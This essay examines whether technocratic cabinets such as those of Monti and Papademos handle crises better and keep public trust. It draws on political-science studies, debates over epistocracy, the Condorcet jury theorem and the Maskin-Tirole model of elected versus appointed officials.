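# Do technocratic governments handle technical crises better, and do they keep public trust?

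## What a technocratic government is and when one is appointed

A technocratic government is a cabinet in which unelected experts, rather than party politicians, serve as prime minister and run most of the ministries. European countries have appointed such governments many times since the Second World War, usually in bad times and for less than a year. The best-known examples date from November 2011, near the peak of the euro area debt crisis. Within about a week, Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the European Central Bank, became prime minister of Greece, and Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, became prime minister of Italy, though neither had ever won an election.

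Their appointments started two arguments that continue today. The first is about whether experts handle a technical crisis better than elected politicians would. A technical crisis is an emergency whose solution depends heavily on specialist knowledge, such as a debt crisis or an epidemic. The second argument is about trust. *Technocratic Governments* (Pastorella, 2016) recalls that critics blamed the two cabinets for growing disaffection with party politics and for the rise of populist parties, which claim to speak for a virtuous people against a corrupt elite.

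Political scientists say a government has input legitimacy when citizens accept it because they had a say in choosing it, and output legitimacy when they accept it because its policies work. A party cabinet can draw on both, while a cabinet of experts starts with little input legitimacy and depends on results. It still has some input legitimacy, because voters in most European countries elect a parliament rather than ministers, and a cabinet of experts needs that parliament's support like any other. But Pastorella points out that voters had no chance to consider the experts appointed in 2011 when they last voted, because their names were not on offer.

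### Who counts as a technocrat

The usual starting point is the definition in *Defining and classifying technocrat‐led and technocratic governments* (McDonnell and Valbruzzi, 2014). It defines a technocrat as someone who, when appointed, has never held public office as a party's representative, has never formally belonged to a party, and has recognised non-party expertise directly relevant to the post. Later political activity does not affect the classification, so Monti counts although he ran in the 2013 Italian election, as does Lamberto Dini, who led a cabinet of experts in 1995 and later served as a minister in party governments.

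The conditions about parties exclude ordinary partisan ministers, who come to office through a party, and technopols, elected politicians who are trained experts in the field they govern. The condition about expertise excludes people from outside politics who do not know the ministry's business. *Technocratic Ministers in Office in European Countries (2000–2020)* (Vittori, Pilet and colleagues, 2023) does not count Letizia Moratti, Italy's education minister from 2001, as a technocrat because her degree was in political science and her career had been in the oil industry.

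Expertise is the hardest condition to apply. Pastorella gives the example of Marin Raykov, a diplomat appointed Bulgaria's technocrat prime minister in 2013 to put the country's finances in order. Many party ministers, meanwhile, are highly qualified. Professors made up about 21% of Italian ministers in the 1950s and 43% in the 1990s. Franco Frattini, who served in Dini's cabinet, told Pastorella that ministers in normal governments are often just as competent, and that the real difference is independence from parties. If Frattini is right, comparing technocrats with politicians means comparing their independence from parties as well as their expertise.

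McDonnell and Valbruzzi sort technocrat-led cabinets into four types by whether technocrats hold a majority of the posts and whether the cabinet can change policy or only handles routine business until an election. Monti's cabinet consisted entirely of independents and had a broad mandate, which makes it a full technocratic government. Papademos led a cabinet with a limited mandate in which party politicians held most of the ministries, so it was a technocrat-led government in the narrower sense. The other two types are caretakers, with or without a majority of party ministers. Panagiotis Pikrammenos, a jurist, led a caretaker cabinet of experts in Greece for one month in 2012 to take the country to an election.

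Pastorella thinks this classification is too strict. A technocratic prime minister is enough to make the cabinet technocratic, in Pastorella's view, because the prime minister sets the tone and gets the attention. Party ministers can put their affiliation aside, as some did by resigning their membership to join Jan Fischer's Czech cabinet in 2009. A large number of independents does not by itself make a government of experts. For example, half the ministers in the cabinet that the socialist António Guterres formed in Portugal in 1995 had no party. Pastorella also does not count the first cabinet of George Vasiliou, an independent businessman who became president of Cyprus in 1988, because he was elected, even though he filled it with newcomers.

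The question of performance needs the strict definition, because nobody can judge whether experts solve crises by looking at a cabinet that lasted a month and had no power to legislate. The wider definition may be better for studying trust, since citizens may react to an unelected prime minister regardless of who the other ministers are.

A standing expert body, such as a central bank, is not a technocratic government. It is a permanent, unelected institution with a legal mandate that elected politicians write in advance for a limited field. A technocratic government controls the whole executive, including decisions on taxes and pensions that parties normally compete over.

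### How many there have been

Very few governments meet the strict definition. McDonnell and Valbruzzi list 24 cabinets led by a technocrat prime minister in 27 EU democracies from the end of the Second World War to June 2013, and only six of them are full technocratic governments. Merzoni and Trombetta count 13 of the 24 as non-caretaker governments. The other seven non-caretaker cabinets therefore had a technocrat at the head but mostly party ministers, and the remaining eleven cabinets were caretakers. Three of the six full technocratic governments date from the last decade of the period.

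Other counts are higher. Pastorella counts 36 cabinets in 30 countries between 1945 and 2015, a third of them since 2009. Some of the additional cabinets are included because national specialists classify them as technocratic, such as two Finnish cabinets of the early 1970s that McDonnell and Valbruzzi leave out. In *Dodging the bullet*, Wratil and Pastorella (2018) count 25 in 29 countries between 1977 and 2013. A broader count finds 53 in 36 countries between 1989 and 2015. It includes Russia, Ukraine and other states outside the EU, and requires only that the prime minister belong to no party. About a third of the 53 took office within five years of their country's first free elections, when parties barely existed. These cabinets are weak evidence of what happens when experts replace established parties, and any average over all 53 mixes the two situations.

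Individual technocratic ministers are much more common than technocratic cabinets. Vittori and colleagues collected data on all 7,035 ministerial appointments in 31 European countries from 2000 to 2020. Their definition of a technocrat is stricter than McDonnell and Valbruzzi's because it also excludes anyone who ever stood for election and lost. Even by this definition, technocrats made up 9.5% of ministers appointed in the 2000s and 14.2% in the 2010s. The share roughly doubled in Southern Europe and more than doubled in the Baltic states, but fell by about a quarter in Northern Europe. About a third of these technocrats came from the senior civil service and a fifth from universities, and they ran justice and health as often as finance.

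Technocratic ministers leave office sooner than partisan ones because cabinets led by technocrats are short-lived. Half of the technocrats had left after about 12 months, against about 17 months for partisan ministers, but the gap disappears among ministers who served under a partisan prime minister. This matters when judging performance, because a government that lasts a year seldom sees the results of its own reforms.

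### Why parties hand over power

Wratil and Pastorella argue that parties give up office when the votes they would lose by governing outweigh the benefits of holding power. In a severe recession or after a large scandal, whoever governs will have to make unpopular decisions with little credibility. Parties can let an outsider govern and take the blame, then return to office when things have calmed down.

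The fullest statistical account is a chapter of Pastorella's thesis, written with Wratil, which covers 473 cabinets in 30 democracies from 1977 to 2013. Technocrats led 26 of them, of which 21 took over after an earlier cabinet had fallen in mid-term and five came directly after an election. For the average cabinet in the sample, a scandal raised the probability of a technocrat prime minister by about 8 percentage points and a recession by about 5, which are large effects given the overall rate of 5.5%. The effect could be larger in individual cases. In Italy, the "clean hands" corruption scandal raised the model's estimated probability of Dini's appointment from 20–30% to 60–70%. Technocrats were also more likely to be appointed after other technocrats, with a probability of about 23% directly after a technocrat and below 10% after three party cabinets in a row.

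Strong presidents and fragmented parliaments made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that they don't matter because, as the thesis acknowledges, 26 cases are too few to show how institutions and crises combine. The results for scandal and recession are more robust. They held when each country was removed in turn and when the analysis used McDonnell and Valbruzzi's list, which differs in seven cases.

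These figures are consistent with the blame explanation, but also with a simpler one, that parties appoint economists because they need their expertise. Alexiadou and Gunaydin's *Commitment or Expertise?* tries to distinguish between the two, using finance ministers in 13 West European democracies since 1980. It argues that a prime minister who wants only expertise can appoint a technopol, an elected politician with a background in economics, who is also skilled at handling parliament. But a technopol has no incentive to push through measures that voters hate. In the paper's account, a technocrat can be relied on to do so because a technocrat's career depends on the respect of other economists.

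On this account, technocrats should appear most often where politicians have the most to lose personally, in electoral systems where candidates depend on their own votes rather than their party's. Alexiadou and Gunaydin found that in a crisis, the odds of appointing a technocrat as finance minister were twice as high in such systems as in party-centred ones, and the odds of appointing an experienced politician were seven times lower. After 2008, the share of finance posts that went to technocrats rose from 10% to 26%, while appointments of economic experts with a political career rose by only half. This is the best available evidence on why parties appoint technocrats, though it covers only finance ministers. If it holds more widely, parties choose technocrats to do unpopular things, and some loss of popularity comes with the job.

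Studies that count all ministers find other causes. *Going technocratic?* (Emanuele, Improta and colleagues, 2022) examined 655 cabinets in 20 West European countries between 1945 and 2021 to explain the share of posts that went to people without a party. It starts from a dilemma that the political scientist Peter Mair described. Governing parties must be responsible, keeping within the limits that markets and European institutions set, and also responsive to what their voters want. A party can disappoint loyal voters and survive, but if its voters are not loyal, it benefits from having someone without a party run the ministry.

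Their measure of loyalty is electoral volatility, the net share of the vote that moves between parties from one election to the next. Each extra point of volatility was associated with a 0.41-point increase in technocrats' share of the cabinet, so the share would be about 8 points higher in a country with a volatility of 20 than in one where no votes moved. The increase was much larger, at 1.18 points, when the volatility came from the birth and death of parties. Technocrats' share was also about 11 points higher in countries that had signed a bailout agreement with the EU and the International Monetary Fund. Economic growth made no difference.

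Pilet, Puleo and Vittori (2023), in *Exploring the Causes of Technocratic Minister Appointments in Europe*, disagree about volatility. In their data, which run from 2000 to 2022 and include Eastern Europe, volatility, growth and unemployment do not predict how many technocrats a cabinet contains. The strongest predictor is the weight of populist parties in the governing coalition. Other things equal, the share of technocrats is about 27 percentage points higher in cabinets formed only by populist parties than in cabinets with no populists. The researchers can only guess why. Populist newcomers may lack qualified people of their own, want to reassure investors, or share the technocrats' belief in a common good that parties obscure.

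The studies disagree partly because they set out to explain different things. A recession seems to help explain why a country gets a technocrat as prime minister, which is rare, but it explains little about how many independents sit in an ordinary cabinet. Pilet and colleagues exclude technocratic and caretaker cabinets, and therefore many crisis appointments, from their main analysis, although their results held when they included non-partisan cabinets. The contradictory findings on volatility are harder to explain. Different periods, different countries or the West European study's looser definition of a technocrat could account for them, but nobody has yet shown which does.

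*From Crisis to Technocracy* (Comedini, 2025) covers the euro crisis, following the twelve countries that used the euro in 2006 up to the year 2015. Only Greece, Italy and Portugal had a technocrat as prime minister or finance minister, and they had the heaviest and most lasting debts. Comedini concludes that debt predicts such appointments better than a fragmented parliament does. But the regressions cover only those three countries, so they cannot explain why Ireland and Spain, which Comedini also lists among the hardest hit, kept politicians in both posts.

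### The selection problem

In these studies, countries turn to technocrats after scandals, in recessions and when voters are deserting the established parties. Technocratic cabinets are also more common in European countries where corruption is widespread and citizens already distrust the parties. Because technocrats take office when things are already going badly, their record cannot be compared directly with that of other governments, a difficulty known as the selection problem.

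Simply comparing technocratic governments with others can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten countries are in crisis, five severely and five mildly. Trust in government falls by 20 points in each severe case and by 5 points in each mild one, whoever governs. Technocrats take over in four of the severe cases and one of the mild ones.

| Invented example | Technocrats take over | Politicians stay |
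|---|---|---|
| Severe crises (trust falls 20 points) | 4 countries | 1 country |
| Mild crises (trust falls 5 points) | 1 country | 4 countries |
| Average fall in trust | 17 points | 8 points |

Trust falls by an average of 17 points under technocrats (20 points in four countries and 5 in one) and 8 points under politicians. Expert rule has no effect on trust in this example, but an observer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it lowers trust by 9 points.

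The solution is to compare governments that faced equally severe crises. Trust falls by 20 points under both kinds of government in the severe cases and by 5 points under both in the mild cases, so the apparent effect disappears. In practice, researchers have to estimate severity themselves. They can measure recessions and scandals, but parties may also respond to things that don't appear in the data, such as a private warning that lenders are about to pull out. Pastorella concedes that some third factor could cause both the crisis and the appointment, and that the thesis's method cannot rule this out.

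The bias can also favour the experts. If parties call them in at the worst moment, conditions may well improve afterwards whoever governs, and comparing the months before and after will make the technocrats look responsible for the recovery. The same caution applies to populist votes. Gains for populist parties are a backlash only if expert rule caused them. If voters were already volatile or populists already strong before the appointment, a populist surge at the next election may have been coming anyway.

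Judgments of a technocratic government's performance depend on which outcomes are measured and when. The usual measures are government borrowing costs, the budget balance, the reforms passed and, in an epidemic, the number of deaths. Borrowing costs move within hours and respond to central banks as well as cabinets. Changes in the budget balance take a year or more to appear, by which time most technocrats have left office. Reforms can be repealed after they pass.

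Public trust can be measured with survey questions about trust in government and satisfaction with democracy, or with turnout and the populist vote. Answers to the two survey questions can diverge, since a person may approve of the ministers but not of how they came to office. Turnout and the populist vote can be measured only at the next election, when voters are judging both the experts and the parties that stepped aside for them.

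## The philosophical case for and against rule by the knowledgeable

The idea that people who know more should have more power is much older than technocratic cabinets. In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose owner is strong but short-sighted and slightly deaf, and knows little about sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one real navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato concluded that philosophers should govern.

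John Stuart Mill made a milder proposal in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Almost every adult would have a vote, but educated people would have more than one. According to the American philosopher David Estlund in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Mill had two motives. He wanted to prevent manual workers, the largest class, from using equal votes to pass laws in their own interest without persuading anyone else. He also thought that a country's institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. Estlund coined the word epistocracy for systems that give more political power to people with more political knowledge, and is one of their leading critics.

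### The argument in three steps

Estlund's later book *Democratic Authority* (2008) breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims, which Kuljanin (2019), in *Why Not a Philosopher King and Other Objections to Epistocracy*, summarises:

1. Truth: at least some political questions have correct answers, whatever procedure people use to decide them.
2. Knowledge: relatively few people know these answers better than others do, or are more likely to find them.
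3. Authority: their knowledge entitles those people to political authority over everyone else.

A democrat could reject the case for rule by the knowledgeable by denying that political questions have right answers, that some people know more than others, or that knowledge gives someone the authority to rule. The first denial is drastic, since it implies that a policy that causes a famine is no worse than one that prevents it. The second is hard to reconcile with the many surveys in which voters cannot name their own representatives. Estlund grants that there are right answers and that some people know more, for the sake of argument, and disputes the step from knowledge to authority.

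Jason Brennan, the American philosopher who wrote *Against Democracy* (2016), defends epistocracy without that step. He relies instead on the negative claim that ignorant, irrational or unreasonable people should not exercise authority over others, because citizens have a right not to be ruled by incompetent people. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (2020), quote his comparison with a jury. Brennan argues that giving everyone the vote is about as unjust as enforcing every jury's verdict, even when there is conclusive evidence that the jurors were incompetent. He admits that restricting the vote is also unjust, but only about as unjust as a minimum voting age.

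Brennan's version still needs evidence that a smaller, better-informed electorate makes better decisions, though it seems easier to defend because it appears to require only a way to identify people who are unfit to rule. Citizens who lose the vote will be ruled by those who keep it, and the right to competent government justifies this only if the remaining voters govern better. Most of the objections are about whether they would.

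Epistocracy can take several forms. Brennan lists six:

- citizens vote only on the aims of policy and leave the means to others;
- a council of experts can veto laws;
- informed people get extra votes;
- only people who pass a test can vote;
- a lottery picks a sample of citizens, who can vote after some training;
- statisticians estimate what the public would choose if it were fully informed, and the government does that.

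### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what a patient ought to eat, but that knowledge doesn't give the doctor the right to control the patient's diet. Similarly, a person can be right about politics without being entitled to other people's obedience.

In Estlund's view, rulers need a justification for their power that nobody could reasonably reject. Rejecting a constitution because it doesn't make the objector king is unreasonable. But a complaint can be mistaken and still be reasonable. Suppose the pope does have superior moral knowledge. People who doubt it are neither crazy nor vicious, so the pope's knowledge cannot justify giving him power over them.

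Defenders of epistocracy can reply that the doctor is a poor comparison. A patient can ignore advice without anyone else having to decide for them, but a country in a debt crisis will adopt some budget, and everyone will have to live with it. Since someone has to rule, the majority's authority needs justifying as well as the experts'.

Estlund answers that epistocracy puts some people formally and permanently under the rule of others, whereas in a democracy a person only loses particular votes. Unequal votes therefore need an extra justification, and if nobody can supply one, equal votes remain the default. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), disputes this default, arguing that if the worry is that rulers coerce people, the natural starting point is no government at all. He adds that in the United States unelected agencies already write rules that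 bind every citizen, and voters control them only indirectly. These points weaken Estlund's claim that democracy needs no special defence. They do less to answer his objection about permanence, because a citizen who loses one vote in a democracy can hope to win the next.

There is also the practical problem of deciding who is knowledgeable. Kuljanin argues that any threshold is either too low or too high. One undergraduate course in economics is too low, because it might teach voters that a minimum wage raises unemployment, while a 2013 survey found prominent economists split on the question. If so little knowledge were enough, better schools and public broadcasting could give it to nearly everyone, and nobody would have to lose the vote. A specialist's degree is too high, because nobody has that level of knowledge in all of economics, health, defence and farming. Kuljanin reports the philosopher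 Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's suggestion that a separate group of experts could decide each issue. But then nobody would be in a position to settle a conflict between, say, the security experts and the privacy experts.

Kuljanin also sees a regress, because the people who write the test must know more than those who take it, somebody who knows even more must choose the test writers, and so on. Brennan replies that ordinary citizens can choose the criteria, since a person needs no medical training to know what makes a good doctor. Kuljanin objects that citizens still couldn't check who meets the criteria. The regress is probably the weaker of the two problems, because professions examine their own recruits without falling into one. But nearly everyone accepts the tests that pilots take, whereas, as Landa and Pevnick point out, reasonable people disagree about who is qualified to govern.

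### The demographic objection

Estlund's best-known objection applies even if people could agree on a test. He argues that educated people may share other traits that make their judgement worse, and that these could cancel the benefit of their education. In many countries graduates are disproportionately white and well-off, and people's race and class affect how they see politics even when they mean well. Estlund thinks this is one of the best reasons for condemning the literacy tests that kept black citizens from voting in the American South until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Mulligan considers the example unfair, because officials designed those tests to exclude black voters and made them so hard that almost anyone would have failed.

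An epistocrat could try to avoid demographic bias by giving extra votes to a group of educated people that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the group might still contain too many racists, which nobody could realistically measure, or have a damaging trait that nobody has thought of. His example is that educated people might be more sexually frustrated than others and therefore govern more puritanically. Estlund doesn't claim that any of this is true. He argues that the justification for extra votes must be one that no reasonable person could reject, so a reasonable suspicion of such a bias is enough to defeat it.

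Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), think Estlund's objection is stronger than he realised, because it exposes selection bias in the epistocrats' reasoning. Epistocrats reason that because knowledge makes a person more likely to vote correctly, knowledgeable people are more likely to vote correctly than others. The second claim does not follow from the first. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them can be at higher risk than people who don't, because people usually take them when their risk is already high.

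Something similar could happen with voters. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little practical reason to study politics. Ingham and Wiens suggest that many people who study it anyway are partisans who enjoy finding support for what they already believe. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 voters include 400 partisans and 600 people with little interest in politics, and that being well informed raises anyone's chance of voting correctly by 10 percentage points.

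| Invented example | Well informed | Chance of voting correctly | Poorly informed | Chance of voting correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans | 320 | 50% | 80 | 40% |
| Uninterested voters | 60 | 70% | 540 | 60% |
| All | 380 | 53% | 620 | 57% |

Knowledge helps every voter in this example, but the well informed do worse on average because most of them are partisans. A test of political knowledge would restrict the vote to the 380 well-informed voters and reduce the average voter's chance of being right from 56% to 53%.

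Brennan replied to the demographic objection by citing evidence that people don't vote mainly out of self-interest. Ingham and Wiens answer that the bias need not involve selfishness or prejudice. A minority might distrust a party because of its racist past, and so vote for the better party in a particular election for reasons unrelated to why it is better. If the majority had better access to university, the people who passed the test would then be less likely to vote correctly.

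Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has a reason to expect informed voters to be better than others, because nobody can count correct votes without first settling which party or policy was correct. They do not conclude that informed voters are worse. One version of epistocracy avoids the problem by choosing voters at random, training them all and letting them all vote, so that they differ from other citizens only in being better informed. Requiring an exam after the training would bring the bias back, because those who passed could differ from other citizens in other ways too.

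Mulligan's main reply to Estlund is that the objection is not a good reason to reject rule by the knowledgeable, because it would equally rule out every plausible alternative. People can reasonably suspect democratic electorates of damaging traits too. Mulligan cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who compared the American public's views with those of economists and concluded that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and foreign trade. Mulligan also complains that no evidence could refute a suspicion about traits that nobody can name.

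This reply works better against Estlund than against Ingham and Wiens, who admit that their argument gives no reason to favour universal suffrage either. But their argument is awkward for democrats, because people living in an epistocracy could use the same reasoning to oppose introducing equal votes. It also weakens the case for some popular reforms, such as giving young people more influence over long-term policy. Their greater stake in the distant future seems a reason to give them that influence, but they may also have traits that make their judgement worse.

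On this view, anyone who proposes a change bears the burden of proof, whatever the present system is. Defenders of democracy can argue that their system has a long record and epistocracy has almost none. Their opponents can point to expert bodies such as central banks and courts, which are partly epistocratic and also have long records. Records of particular institutions are better evidence than speculation about voters' hidden traits, but they are rarely enough to determine how a new arrangement with different people in charge would perform.

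### A council of experts

Brennan's veto council is closer to a technocratic government than any scheme that gives knowledgeable citizens extra votes. Anyone could join the council by passing an exam, and citizens could vote on what the exam should cover. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, treats it as the most serious rival to ordinary democracy, since everyone would formally have the same chance of joining and nobody would need money for a campaign.

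Vandamme judges political decisions by whether they use effective means to achieve their aims and whether they are impartial, giving everyone's basic interests equal weight. Experts might choose more effective means, but Vandamme expects them to be less impartial. Without elections to fear, some would pursue their own interests or give in to lobbyists. Others would mean well but misjudge what immigrants or manual workers need, because they had never lived like them and had no campaign to force them to listen. An exam could not solve this, because candidates can pretend to be impartial, and people who are impartial when they take it can change once they have power.

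Brennan responds to the first danger by arguing that in a large council no member's vote is likely to be decisive, and that people whose votes are not decisive tend to support what they think is good for the country. Vandamme accepts the evidence for this but says that even public-spirited people see the common good from their own position in society. Brennan also argues that anyone who accepts constitutional courts should accept the council, because courts already strike down laws. Vandamme finds the comparison weak because judges must justify their rulings by reference to a constitution that others wrote, while council members could veto a law simply because they thought it unwise.

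Making the council answerable to parliament would reduce the danger of abuse, but it would also remove much of the independence that was the reason for having a council. Vandamme would accept a council that only gave advice. Vandamme admits that the argument is mostly theoretical, and existing democracies are far from impartial. Vandamme claims only that giving everyone a vote is the safest known protection against biased government. That is a reason to be wary of experts with unchecked power, but we can infer little from it about how well they would manage an emergency.

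### Many voters against a few experts

Some democrats go further and argue that a large group of ordinary people can be wiser than a few experts. Aristotle compared such a group to a feast with many contributors, which can be better than one provided by a single person. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved a precise version of this claim, now known as the jury theorem. It applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each member judges independently and is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

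The calculation adds up the chances of all the ways in which a majority can be right. Take five experts who are each right 80% of the time:

- exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205;
- exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410;
- all five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328.

The total is 0.942, so the majority of the experts is right about 94% of the time. A majority of 101 ordinary voters who are each right 55% of the time is right only about 84% of the time, but with 1,001 such voters the figure rises to over 99%, which is better than the experts. Mulligan gives a more extreme case, in which a majority vote among more than 2,633 people who are each right 52% of the time outperforms a single ruler who is right 98% of the time.

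The theorem also implies that larger electorates do worse when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 49% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 42% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters only about 26%. A small change in individual competence around 50% therefore determines whether a larger electorate helps or hurts, and nobody can measure voters' competence precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that threshold.

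The assumption that people judge independently is the other weak point. Suppose that on one decision in ten everybody relies on the same false report and gets it wrong, while the figures above hold for the other nine.

| Chance that the majority is right | All errors independent | One decision in ten goes wrong for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts, each right 80% of the time | 94% | 85% |
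| 101 voters, each right 55% of the time | 84% | 76% |
| 1,001 voters, each right 55% of the time | 99.9% | 90% |

Both groups become less accurate, and the large electorate can no longer get close to certainty, because its majority cannot be right more than 90% of the time however many people vote. Experts can also make the same mistakes as each other, because they often share training, data and models. In the extreme case, five economists who always agree are no better than one, so if each is right 80% of the time, their majority is too. The theorem therefore favours whichever group makes more varied mistakes, but it does not show which group that is.

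Landa and Pevnick doubt that voters in a mass election meet the theorem's conditions. Campaigns with money and good data can push many people towards the same mistake, and in a large electorate each person has little reason to study the issues. They think the conditions are more likely to hold in a parliament, or when voters judge results they have experienced themselves. In response to Aristotle's feast, Estlund argues that even if a wide debate produces better ideas, a few wise people could listen to it and then vote alone. The value of discussion therefore does not establish a right to an equal vote.

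The figure of 80% for experts is also open to doubt. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, analyzes more than 80,000 forecasts he collected from the 1980s to 2003 from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a rise, a fall or little change. The average expert did little better than a person who gave each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields, though both beat undergraduates. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

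In his earlier research, Tetlock mostly asked experts long-range questions about complicated events. The results cast doubt on an expert who claims to know how a pension cut will affect the economy in five years, but much less on one who has to work out how much debt falls due next month. His later research gives more support to the idea of expertise. In forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, volunteers with the best scores in the first year continued to beat the others in later years. Good political judgement seems to exist, but a record of tested forecasts is a better guide to it than a title or a famous name. Technocratic ministers are usually appointed for their careers and qualifications rather than for such a record.

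### Expert ministers whom parliament can remove

Giving informed citizens more votes and appointing an expert as minister are separate proposals, though arguments about technocracy often treat them as one. When a parliament accepts an expert as finance minister, no citizen loses a vote, and the parliament can still remove the minister. Because the minister's authority comes from elected representatives, the expert/boss fallacy has little force against such an appointment. Estlund rejects extra votes for the educated but is not sure he wants to abolish the greater power of appointed officials and judges.

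Pastorella defends technocratic cabinets on the grounds that constitutions permit them in the countries that have had them, and that parliaments can reject them. Italy's constitution allows ministers from outside parliament, and Greece's requires the president to ask a senior judge to lead the country to an election if every other attempt to form a government fails. In Portugal in 2011, the head of state supported a technocratic government, but the parties chose to hold an election. Monti's cabinet began with more parliamentary support than any other in the history of the Italian Republic.

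Whether the power of removal is enough depends on what makes elected rulers competent. Landa and Pevnick argue that representative democracy is itself a kind of epistocracy, since a small group makes the decisions and, under well-designed institutions, knows more than the public. It can produce competent rulers in two ways. First, holding office gives members of parliament a reason to study the issues, because each is far more likely than an ordinary voter to change the outcome. Those who want to keep their seats also have a reason to use their knowledge for the voters' benefit. Second, voters remove bad representatives over a series of elections and keep better ones.

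Landa and Pevnick say that neither mechanism requires people to agree in advance on who is wise. If a group of rulers turns out to be biased, voters will see poor results and can replace them, so the demographic objection is much weaker. They describe what well-designed institutions could achieve and accept that many existing democracies fall short.

This account only partly fits technocratic ministers. Their decisions matter a great deal, so they have reason to study the issues. But those who do not plan to stand for election have no voters to fear, and Landa and Pevnick suspect that power without accountability may be worse than having neither. Parliament can supply some of the missing accountability, but parties that appointed technocrats to take the blame for unpopular measures have little reason to step in when those measures prove unpopular. Repeated elections do little to select these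 leaders, because their governments are short-lived and few of them ever stand for election.

The demographic objection also carries over, but its strength depends on the task. Ingham and Wiens don't want voters to choose between two bridge designs. Engineers differ from other people in many ways, but few of those differences affect which design they think will stand up, and officials can exclude engineers with a conflict of interest. In politics, a person's other traits are more likely to affect the decision. One of Mulligan's examples is about a presidential candidate, but it fits a finance minister well. A citizen might accept that experience in international finance is useful but worry that people who acquire it care less about social justice.

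A technical crisis involves both technical and political decisions. Experts have a strong claim to calculate how much a bankrupt state can repay. But deciding whether pensioners, taxpayers or bondholders should bear the losses is a political choice, and financial experts may have sympathies that affect how they make it.

Pastorella answers that the parties set the aims and the technocrats look for efficient ways to achieve them, so the parties remain responsible for who gains and who loses. Landa and Pevnick, writing about elected officials, see two problems with any such division of labour. If citizens ask officials to reduce inequality and they reduce it slightly, people without expertise cannot tell whether more was possible. Means and ends are also hard to separate, because what an expert treats as a means, such as cutting a pension, may be what another person cares about most. The division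 should therefore work best when the mandate is narrow and parliament has its own advisers who can check the experts' claims. Pastorella concedes that technocrats have political preferences and thinks it reasonable to expect them to admit it.

Pastorella concludes more broadly that technocratic governments differ from party governments in degree rather than in kind. Party governments also carry out policies that international rules largely dictate, and the main parties have come to resemble one another. Technocratic cabinets are a symptom rather than a cause of this decline. This is a limited defence of technocracy, because Pastorella says that such cabinets meet the standards of party democracy only because those standards have fallen.

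### Disagreement about the common good

Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, argues that technocracy and populism, which critics often present as opposites, share an idea of representation that conflicts with party government. Both assume that society has a single common interest that somebody can identify directly, without parties competing to represent different groups. Populists find it in the will of the people, and technocrats find it by reasoning about evidence. Both leave little room for legitimate disagreement about the common good, because populists see opponents as enemies of the people and technocrats see them as ignorant of the facts.

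Party politics rests on a different assumption, that people have conflicting interests and values and that the losing side may be as reasonable as the winners. Pastorella reports critics' argument that when technocratic cabinets claim to know best, all opposition looks irresponsible, but doubts that debate stops under such governments. Technocrats lack loyal voters, so they may have to justify their decisions more carefully than a party would, and people can argue about policy without dividing along party lines.

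Some politicians combine populist and technocratic appeals. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' review of the book *Technopopulism*, leaders such as Tony Blair and Emmanuel Macron suggested that they could both realise the popular will and turn it efficiently into policy. If so, elected leaders, like unelected experts, can deny that disagreement is legitimate.

Caramani describes technocracy as an ideal, but real cabinets of experts depend on parties that can vote them down. How far the criticism applies to a cabinet depends on what its ministers claim to know. A finance minister who says the state will run out of money in March may only be reporting arithmetic, but one who says there is only one responsible way to find the money is treating a dispute about who should pay as a technical question.

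## Formal models of when unelected experts should decide

Economists have used formal models to study which decisions come out better when made by someone who does not face election. In these models, a few imaginary people have stated aims and information, and the economists work out mathematically what each would do. Such models can identify the circumstances that favour an expert over a politician, but they cannot prove that technocrats handled the euro crisis well.

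### Pandering to voters

Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), compare politicians, who must win re-election, with "judges", who keep their posts whatever they decide. Their judges include appointed officials with equally secure jobs. In their model, both politicians and judges know which decision is best for the public, and voters don't. Any advantage of unelected officials therefore comes from their job security, not from knowing more than politicians.

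Suppose a government has to choose once between options A and B, and voters think A has a 60% chance of being right. The official learns which option is right, but an elected official who badly wants re-election chooses A regardless, because voters would take B as a sign that the official doesn't share their aims. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering. The official is right 60% of the time, so a referendum would have worked just as well.

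An unelected official has no reason to pander, so one who shares the public's aims makes the right choice and one with opposed aims makes the wrong one. If the official shares the public's aims with probability p, the choice is right with probability p. When voters are 60% sure of A, appointment is therefore better only if p exceeds 0.6. If they were 90% sure, p would have to exceed 0.9. Maskin and Tirole expect voters to be less sure on technical questions, which is why appointment does better there in their model.

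Extending the example to two terms shows that elections can also do good. Suppose p is 0.7 and second-term officials do what they prefer, because they will not face another election.

| Invented example | Right in first term | Right in second term |
|---|---|---|
| Unelected official | 70% | 70% |
| Elected official who cares most about office; voters learn nothing before the election | 60% | 70% |
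| Elected official who cares most about the decision; voters learn nothing before the election | 70% | 74% |
| Elected official who cares most about office; voters are likely to learn whether the choice was right | 100% | 70% |

In the third row, voters re-elect officials who chose A and replace those who chose B. This raises the share of officials who have the right aims, because officials with the wrong aims choose B 60% of the time and those with the right aims 40%. In the last row, even officials with the wrong aims choose correctly because they fear exposure. Suppose staying in office is worth three times as much to an official as getting their way on this decision, and voters keep an official if they have learned nothing. Then a chance of more than one in three that voters will find out is enough to make the official choose correctly.

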